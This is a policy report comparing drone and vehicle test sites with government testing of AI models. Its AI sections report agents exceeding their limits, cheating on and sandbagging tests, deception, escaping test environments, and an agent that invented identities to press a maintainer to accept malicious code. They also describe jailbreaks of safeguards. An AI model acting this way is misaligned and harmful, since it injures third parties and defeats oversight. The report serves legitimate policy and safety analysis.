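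### Why companies use drone test sites

American drone test sites are more closely connected to official decisions, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls who may fly. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to establish six sites, which began operating in 2014. A seventh joined in 2016. Universities, state bodies and an airport run them.

The sites hold FAA certificates for flights that the ordinary rules don't allow, such as flights beyond the operator's sight. To fly under one of these certificates, a company leases its drone to the site, which may be faster than applying to the FAA itself. The site also provides launch pads, pilots, help from people who know the FAA's procedures and, where necessary, a small plane to follow the drone.

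The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 14,917 test flights under the program between April 2015 and December 2018 (*Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2020). Virginia's site had the most, with 4,379. New Mexico's, which joined last, had 267.

Flights peaked at 6,008 in 2016 and fell to 2,788 in 2018. FAA officials attributed the drop partly to a rule that took effect in August 2016, which let people fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without individual permission if they flew low and by day, kept the drone in sight and did not fly over people. Companies with simple tests no longer needed a site's certificate. This suggests that many customers had come to the sites for permission to fly, and that demand for a test site depends heavily on what the law forbids elsewhere.

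Useful work at the sites probably fell less than the number of flights did. The FAA's count mainly covers flights under the sites' certificates, so it leaves out many that staff arranged under the new rule. Some site managers also told GAO that their remaining customers had larger and more complicated projects.

The sites had served more than 440 public and private users by the time of GAO's review. One user tested radio links for inspecting gas pipelines, and another tested a large aircraft meant to carry passengers without a pilot on board. Several projects involved defence or policing. One company was developing a large surveillance drone solely for military use abroad, while another had tested equipment for drones that it sold for work such as intercepting drugs. The US Coast Guard was also a customer.

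Eleven of the 18 users GAO interviewed said a test site had significantly helped their research and development. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the sites recommended some of the users to GAO, and GAO warned against generalising from the interviews.

### Decisions that drone tests changed

Testing helped an insurance company get FAA permission to inspect damaged homes with small drones that fly over people and out of the operator's sight. The company spent more than a year building a safety case with the Virginia site. The work included dozens of experiments on risks such as a drone losing power over a house, where it could damage the roof or injure someone below. In November 2018 the FAA permitted the flights in sparsely populated communities across the country.

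Everyone involved had a reason to do this work properly. The company needed permission, the FAA needed evidence before granting it, and the site earned fees for helping to produce that evidence. AV developers had no comparable incentive at the sites designated in 2017, because no federal permission depended on their test results.

Tests have also affected rules for other operators. The FAA used data from a university research project at one site to develop a noise standard for drones. Six sites took part in an FAA-funded project on detecting drones near airports, which informed minimum performance standards for detection equipment. The FAA also gave the test sites unusually flexible certificates. After seeing that the sites maintained an acceptable level of safety, it became confident enough to give other operators more freedom.

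### What the FAA did with the flight data

The FAA had hoped to learn much more. It built a database of test flights that recorded the duration of each flight, any accident, and other details. It could have checked, for example, whether accidents and lost radio links were more common with certain types of drone or at certain times of day. In 2016 the FAA said it would analyse the data for trends and share them with the industry. Three years later it still had no plan for the analysis, and GAO found that it had used data from the sites directly in only a few cases.

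Part of the problem was that the FAA didn't pay for the sites' general operations. Officials told GAO that under federal spending law, they couldn't direct a site's research, or obtain research data beyond the required operating and safety records, unless the FAA paid for it. But this doesn't explain why the FAA made so little use of the records it already had.

The FAA was also reluctant to publish what it knew. Officials didn't want to appear to promote the test sites, since the FAA regulates the industry, and they worried about revealing customers' proprietary information. Some customers didn't want anyone to know they had used a site. The FAA compiled an annual fact book that linked the sites' research to the agency's plans, but only FAA staff could read it. Officials also intended to keep the program's final report to Congress private.

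Thirteen of the 18 users, and managers at all seven sites, told GAO that little information about the research was public. Eleven users wanted the FAA to include more about the sites on its website and in its planning documents, so protecting clients can't explain all of the secrecy. The FAA could report how often drones of a certain size lose contact with their operators without revealing a company's name or designs. Even a total from a site as small as New Mexico's might identify a customer, but the FAA could combine figures from several sites.

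GAO recommended that the FAA write a plan for analysing the data and tell the public more about how the program informed its decisions. The FAA issued an analysis plan in September 2020 and added descriptions of the sites' research to its website that year. The online entry for GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) lists both recommendations as closed and implemented. GAO closed the first because the FAA had written a plan, but that isn't evidence that the analysis later changed any rules.

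### Who pays and who publishes

Some of the same problems remained in 2025, when the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments, reviewed the FAA's research partnerships for a study that Congress had ordered. Its *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025) found that the FAA shared information with its partners, and the partners with one another, only to a limited extent and sometimes inconsistently.

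The academy's report says the sites receive no federal money for their general operations and depend largely on fees. Federal agencies do pay for particular projects, and some managers had told GAO that contracts with NASA were their largest source of income. The sites have room for more customers but are reluctant to hire staff or buy equipment because next year's income is uncertain. Customers can also go to a NASA or military range that doesn't need an FAA certificate, or test in another country where it may be faster and cheaper.

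How much the public learns depends on who pays for the test. The academy describes three arrangements:

| Who tests | Who pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| A group of universities doing research for the FAA | The FAA, with matching contributions from the universities | The results, because Congress requires the group to share them |
| Companies that win FAA contracts to test at the sites | The company and the FAA | Sometimes a report, although the contracts don't require one |
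| Ordinary customers of the sites | The customer | Usually nothing, because the customer owns the data and the FAA receives only flight records |

The contracts with companies offer a small test of whether publication drives customers away. Only 3 of the 12 projects in the first two rounds led to a public report, but all 17 in the next two did. The FAA still awarded six contracts in the fifth round, so at least some companies were willing to take part after publication had become normal. But they were also getting federal money, and they may have had a say in what the reports left out. This is some evidence that a government can get more published when it shares the cost, but not that customers who pay the full price would accept the same terms.

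Site managers told the academy that they wanted the FAA to be clearer about what data it needed. Congress addressed this in 2024 by ordering the agency to tell the sites what data to collect and how to remove identifying details, to make it easier for the agency to get the data. The academy recommended that the FAA also ask Congress for baseline funding, which would help the sites lower their prices and keep experienced staff.

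In January 2026 the FAA announced two more drone test sites, run by the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and the Indiana Economic Development Corporation, according to Route Fifty's *Feds announce two new drone test sites* (2026). The FAA's *UAS Test Site Program*, updated in July, gives the nine sites' main objective as verifying that drones and their operations are safe before they join other air traffic.

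### Judging the sites by their own aims

ACM's defenders can fairly say that Michigan built it to attract jobs and investment. Nobody promised taxpayers a public record of how each vehicle performed, so the lack of one doesn't mean that ACM has failed. But the state should then judge ACM by the jobs it was meant to bring. ACM can attribute the shortfall in jobs to the pandemic and the slump in AV development, neither of which it could control. It has also served more than 200 customers over ten years.

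Confidentiality also helps to attract competing companies to a shared track. Without it, Waymo could test at its own proving grounds instead, but a start-up might have nowhere else to test. If companies stopped using the track, the public would still not see their results, and some dangerous faults might go unnoticed until the vehicles were on the road.

These arguments are weaker for the federal programs. The transport department required proving grounds to commit to sharing safety data as a condition of designation in 2017, and the FAA's program exists to verify safety, so helping companies develop their products isn't enough to make either program a success. The drone sites have done much better than the designated proving grounds because their tests have supported several FAA decisions. But the FAA could have learned more from the records it already held of thousands of flights.

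A site can publish totals without breaking confidentiality. ACM could report each year how many hours went to AVs, to conventional vehicles and to other work. It could also ask customers to report anonymously whether a test revealed a safety fault, and what kind. Michigan is in a good position to ask for this while it negotiates over the $35 million loan, and Congress could set similar terms if it gives the drone sites baseline funding. Customers would lose very little, as long as no category was small enough to identify one of them.

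## What government testers of AI models can find

The government bodies that test AI models choose the tests themselves, unlike most vehicle and drone test sites. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which still called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new name and describes the center as the industry's main government contact for testing.

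### How a test before release works

In a pre-deployment evaluation, government staff test an AI model before its developer releases it. They can't test every model, so in its first year AISI concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best available.

Developers give testers access voluntarily. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards include separate filters that block dangerous requests and training that makes the model itself refuse them. Testers can't learn from a refusal what the model could have done, so they need a version that will answer. They can test the safeguards separately by trying to get past them.

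AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are realistic simulations of computer networks. The model acts as an agent, meaning it uses software tools to work through many steps by itself, and the tester gives it a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon is harder to test, because testers can't let a volunteer build one. They instead measure skills that would help, such as interpreting a protein sequence.

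Experts from other government agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through a joint taskforce. The developer can then fix a problem before release, although NIST describes such improvements as voluntary. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

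### What the published tests found

In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated attacks. AISI also compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

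If the gap between closed and downloadable models holds, a government that finds a dangerous hacking skill in a new closed model has perhaps half a year before people can download a model with the same skill and try to remove its safeguards.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, summarises an early AISI report on an Anthropic model. With access to specialist software, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The testers also tried jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most cases.

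Safeguards have improved since then. MLex (2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and could still jailbreak all of them, but that doing so took 40 times longer than it had two years earlier. A jailbreak that once took ten minutes would now take nearly seven hours, which would deter a casual user but probably not a determined group. AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards, but the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its findings.

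GAO, the auditor that reviewed the drone test sites, tested AI products already on the market. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that GAO investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards. This kind of test needs no special access from the developer and examines the version the public uses. But it comes after release, when other people may have found the same weakness.

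A model that fails a test of dangerous skills may still have those skills. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success on a test proves a model can do at least that much, but it's unclear how far the skill carries over to other settings. If a model succeeds at a certain attack in 5% of attempts, ten attempts would reveal the skill only 40% of the time, while a hundred would almost certainly reveal it. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests could lead people to underestimate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI has also experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model downplays its abilities during a test.

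Successes can mislead too. AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer through a flaw in the test hasn't shown the skill the testers wanted to measure, so someone has to read the records of what it did.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

Models can also do well on a test because they have seen the questions before. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, which may include published tests and their answers. Suppose a model could solve half of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 40% of the test. It gets all of those right and half of the rest, so it scores 70% instead of 50%.

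In July 2026 another part of NIST started a program to prevent this. In *NIST AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST (2026) explains that outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them all on the same data with the same scoring, without letting the developers see the data. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty.

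NIST's AI Technology Evaluation Program began with three tests and results from one model. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) says the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

These tests measure how well a model does useful work, not whether it would help someone make a weapon. They are closer to what supporters of a public proving ground for vehicles want, since a neutral examiner gives everyone the same test and reports the results by name. But AITE is voluntary, like Mcity's tests, so a company that expects to do badly can choose not to take part.

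### What developers find for themselves

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

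This is good evidence for self-testing. OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model, and gave up a planned release because of it. A developer can also test a model throughout training and retest it after every change, while government testers usually see an almost finished version.

But OpenAI set the standard and judged whether the model met it. A cancelled release makes the news, while outsiders may never learn that a company released a model that narrowly missed its standard. One cancellation therefore can't show how reliably OpenAI stops bad models.

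AISI tested for a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, and published the results in September. The tests simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than previous OpenAI models. AISI and OpenAI both found agents exceeding their instructions in tests of closely related models, which makes it less likely that either result came from a quirk of one tester's methods.

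Some risks now arise before any model is ready for release, as AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). OpenAI appears to agree. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A government test just before release would come too late for these risks, much as a driving test before driverless service would have come too late for Uber in Tempe. At this earlier stage, the developer has to do most of the testing, though outsiders could check its documents.

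### What a government adds

**Classified knowledge** is the hardest thing for testers outside government to supply. A company's chemist may be able to tell that a model's answer about a nerve agent is accurate, but not whether it contains the one step that has held real attackers back, which a government specialist may know. NIST's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, so specialists can use what they know without disclosing it to the company. However, the public may have to take their conclusion on trust.

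A government can also judge models from different companies by the same standard. Companies can test a rival's public product, but they would struggle to get the version without safeguards. AISI and CAISI have both tested models from several companies. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of institutes finished its first guidance on good testing practice that same month.

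The standards for measuring models are still unfinished. After the agreements in May, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it wasn't clear which testing standards CAISI would use. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what people can do. One way to measure it is to give the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model. If 30% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, chance could easily explain a difference that small, so two institutes could run the same test and disagree.

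Independence is the weakest of the three arguments, at least in the United States. Government testers don't sell the models they test, but they have political superiors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The center had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). An administration may want American companies to do well, or want to embarrass a particular one, and either wish could affect a test.

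### The incident at AISI

In late July 2026, a routine hacking test at AISI reached real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

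In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that were not part of the task. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It made up several online identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm.

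Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). But like the seven Waymo cars that entered the same roadworks, the runs weren't independent events. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

AISI had made some of the tasks harder by mistake. In several runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the agent couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear with earlier models that this instruction was necessary.

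The discovery is valuable because nobody had planned to test for it, and AISI presents it as the kind of thing it exists to find. But the evaluation was less controlled than AISI suggests. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents live, and a stranger outside the institute rejected the malicious code.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened limits on internet access, and introduced live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It has also been arranging for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review the incident. This is sensible because an institute investigating its own accident has the same conflict of interest as a company evaluating its own product.

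Private testing has gone wrong in a similar way. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by one of its partners. The testers had told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Companies as well as governments therefore need to contain their tests better.

### Realistic tests and sealed ones

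Testing an agent in a sealed network may understate what it could do for a criminal, because it can't look up a manual, download a program or write to a stranger as a hacker can. But an agent with internet access may cause real harm during the test. After its investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Vehicle testers deal with this problem by using a soft dummy in place of a pedestrian. The equivalent for an agent is an imitation of the internet, with a fake software project and simulated maintainers. AISI simulates supply-chain attacks so that it can examine the behaviour without involving the public.

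But the simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. A model may also recognise the imitation and behave differently. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed environments worked out the institute's name and the identity of a person running the system, despite initial precautions. Testers who reset the environment before every run would also have missed the cooperation between agents in July, because no agent would have found anything left by another.

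A partial solution is to let an agent download approved tools but stop it from posting messages or uploading files. If it tries to contact a stranger, the testers can record and block the attempt. The attempt is usually enough to judge whether the model respects its limits, but not to measure how dangerous it would be in a criminal's hands, since the testers won't learn whether the deception would have worked.

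### Risks that appear only in use

In 2026 Anthropic added a 24-hour review before employees could use its Mythos Preview model more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks involving networks were hard to test in a short time. Running hundreds of agents at once would help to find rare faults in short tasks, but not a fault that appears on the third day of a job, because no agent would get that far in a 24-hour review.

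The consequences also depend on which real systems an agent reaches. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if a test had shown that the agent was willing to break into systems, it couldn't have shown how well that portal would withstand an attack or how long the government would take to learn of a breach.

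Other risks depend on how people use a model. A company may connect it to a payment system that the testers never saw, or thousands of customers may set agents to work on the same websites. Testers can try a few such situations in advance, but someone has to watch for the rest once the model is in use.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that controls should therefore rely mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, with testing before release as only one part. This seems right for a model that people use through the developer's service, because the developer can restrict or withdraw it when something goes wrong. With an open-weight model, monitoring may reveal the problem, but the developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, and it has to allow for changes users may make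 afterwards. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training by users might undo it.

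## Who gets access to AI models for testing, and who sees the results

Anyone can test an AI model that is already on sale. To test one before release, or with its safeguards removed, a government has to get it from the developer, who can refuse in the United States and Britain.

| Tester | Who grants access | Who pays | Who sees the results | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, under agreements with developers | The developer | US taxpayers | The government and the developer | Voluntary changes to the model |
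| US agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | The developer | US taxpayers | The government, which shares assessments as it sees fit | Early access for partners that the government helps choose |
| AISI | The developer | British taxpayers | The British government, the developer and, often, the public | Voluntary changes to the model |
| EU test facilities for AI | The customer, who brings its own product | The EU, its member states and the customer | Mainly the customer | Improvements to the product |

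### Voluntary agreements in the United States

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements left out other leading developers and didn't provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI, NIST's testing center, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older partnerships continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Later that month the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, removed a page about the new agreements from its website without explanation, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports.

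CAISI has little money for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings the total to $15 million, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million.

CAISI also has no legal power to make anyone act on its findings. On June 12, 2026, another part of the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended them worldwide within 90 minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing the government for records. The department used an export-control power it had never applied to an AI model, and lifted the controls on June 30.

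CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the order. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between officials, business leaders and advisers close to the president. The US government can take a model offline quickly, but nobody outside it knows what test result, if any, would lead it to do so. In Singapore, an AV company at least knows which tests come before a decision.

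### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Anthropic's suspension, President Trump signed an order on AI security, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

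A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. An earlier plan called for a mandatory 90-day review, according to the technology news site TNW.

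A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that the review may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses could face national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Anthropic's suspension makes this more plausible, since a developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's models in an afternoon has a strong reason to cooperate.

The public also began to learn less from CAISI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on June 9 that the White House had reined in the center. Senator Budd's office (2026) cited the article in a letter and asked officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause on public reports while agencies carried out the order. But the center still wasn't publishing in November, according to ABC News.

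Ted Budd, the senator who wrote the letter, supports the NSA's involvement. He argues that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. If so, the pause hurts one of the administration's own aims, because unpublished warnings do little to help businesses.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework, the rules for voluntary review, by the order's deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff then went through the finished version with invited companies but didn't publish it. One official quoted in the complaint said that the rules being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

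Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

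A late version of a model is closer to what the public will use, but testing it comes too late to address risks that arise in training or internal use. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the limits on access may also apply to the developer's own staff during the review. This would reduce the risk from internal use for up to 30 days, but not in the months before the review.

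The framework leaves out open models. If the reports are right, this is a serious gap, because developers can't recall open models after release. The US government can't make a Chinese developer submit a model, but it could have invited American developers to submit theirs. One commercial argument for the exclusion is that it spares companies trying to catch up with the leaders another hurdle. But according to Nolan, some open-model developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

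### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy requested the US AI evaluation framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1. The White House science office soon released 132 pages with almost everything of interest blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

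The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government nevertheless declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, gives details from the government's letter. The government withheld all 60 pages that it had found:

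- The framework itself takes up seven pages.
- A draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority, takes up another seven.
- The other 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government says it drew up these lists from the companies' confidential customer lists.

The government relies partly on the national security exemption to withhold the framework. That exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless the government classified the framework afterward. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

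### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep some tests and results secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models on them and the scores would lose their meaning. Detailed results could also show criminals which model to use for a particular kind of attack. Developers might stop handing over unreleased products if rivals could learn from the reports.

Protect Democracy accepts part of this argument. Its complaint says it isn't seeking the classified tests or the thresholds for covered models. It wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for giving or withholding access. Keeping these from the public does little to stop companies from exploiting the rules, since the companies best placed to do so have already read them. Foreign governments might learn something from the text, but the administration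 hasn't publicly explained what harm that would do.

It is harder to decide whether to name the trusted partners. A published list could reveal a developer's customers and show hackers which organisations have a powerful model. But early access is valuable to a business, and companies left off the list can't tell whether the government had a good reason to exclude them. The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming them.

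Critics come from several political directions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable AI rules, calls the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and writes, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes heavy regulation and told Fortune that the White House was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Both worry about officials using powers that nobody else can check.

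A recent accident suggests that developers can disclose more than they usually do. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy points out that about six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI invited, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of what the agents did.

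OpenAI's explanation of the break-in is a useful precedent for publishing failures, but it doesn't settle whether examiners should publish their tests. The public already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI had less to lose by explaining it. It is also safer to describe an attack after fixing the weakness than to publish a test that is still in use. But if government testers publish neither their methods nor their results, the public learns almost nothing about a model's safety from a statement that they have reviewed it.

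### Britain's seventeen days without early access

AISI has published far more than CAISI recently, including unflattering results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an account of its own accident in July. Developers also publish some of AISI's findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that it reported privately, so the difference in published findings doesn't show that AISI is better at testing.

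But AISI can't compel a developer to share a model. In September 2026, *Politico* reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to models the companies had launched on September 22. A senior US official told *Politico* that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model to AISI, so American pressure may not be the whole explanation.

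On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

A developer can release a model in less than seventeen days. AISI could then test the public version, as any customer can, but it would have lost the chance to report a fault before release and might not get a copy without safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI as highly effective, but it still lost access because of a request from another country's government.

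A tester that depends on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings, since it will want access to the company's next model. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra is evidence that AISI doesn't always withhold such findings. But outsiders can't see which findings it has left out, or whether wanting to keep its access influenced those omissions.

Parliament could solve part of the problem by requiring developers to give AISI access to a model before offering it in Britain. A developer could still obey a request from Washington by delaying its British launch. The law would also give AISI much less power over a model that an American company uses only internally than over one sold in Britain.

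Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also do work that doesn't depend on early access. It could help set requirements for private firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them. This seems sensible, although a private tester would also need the developer's cooperation to examine anything beyond the public product.

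### The EU's test facilities for AI

Access is less of a problem at the European Union's testing and experimentation facilities, because companies bring their own products. The European Commission and member states launched four networks of these facilities in January 2023, covering health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. They set aside more than €220 million for the first five years and split the cost. A company with a fruit-picking robot, for example, can test it on a real farm with help from engineers who know the machinery and the rules.

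The facilities are open to technology companies across Europe, and smaller firms pay reduced prices. The case for public funding is the same as for Michigan's test track. The Commission also expects the facilities to help authorities run regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new AI under a regulator's supervision.

These facilities mainly help firms develop products and prepare for the market. A good result may help a company show that it meets EU law, but the facility doesn't decide whether the product may be sold. Farm trials and hospital tests also don't replace AISI's work, because they examine products for particular uses, not whether a general-purpose model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The facilities should be judged by whether companies built better products than they would have without the subsidy, which is hard to measure from the number of customers alone.

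### Proposals for compulsory testing and publication

Several American proposals would replace voluntary cooperation with legal requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a 2025 bill, would require evaluation of certain AI systems before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argues that AI governance should happen where people can see and question it.

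Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST. CAISI would license private auditors, and each leading developer would have to employ one. Transformer reports that a developer wouldn't have to follow its auditor's recommendations. An auditor that found a fault therefore couldn't keep the model off the market. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make CAISI harder to sideline, but developers could still refuse it access to their models.

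The government could also use its power as a customer to get models tested. In May the administration was considering requiring the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). This is weaker than requiring a test before any sale, because a developer could avoid it by giving up government business, but officials wouldn't need to restrict sales to everyone else.

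The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the review voluntary but bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. It would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. At present, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and also decides which models meet it. The research centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

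Opponents of compulsory testing worry about delay. If a 30-day review delayed a closed model's release by the full 30 days, it would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the model's four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models in hacking. The delay would be shorter if the review ran while the developer was still preparing the launch, which seems to be the plan under the voluntary process.

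Agencies would also need enough staff. If five developers each submitted six models a year and every review took 30 days, two or three models would be under review at any time. Each review would need specialists in hacking and, under a broader law, biology and other fields. CAISI would struggle to do this on $10 million a year. The federal cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. If Congress made testing compulsory without funding it, agencies would have to choose between long delays and superficial reviews.

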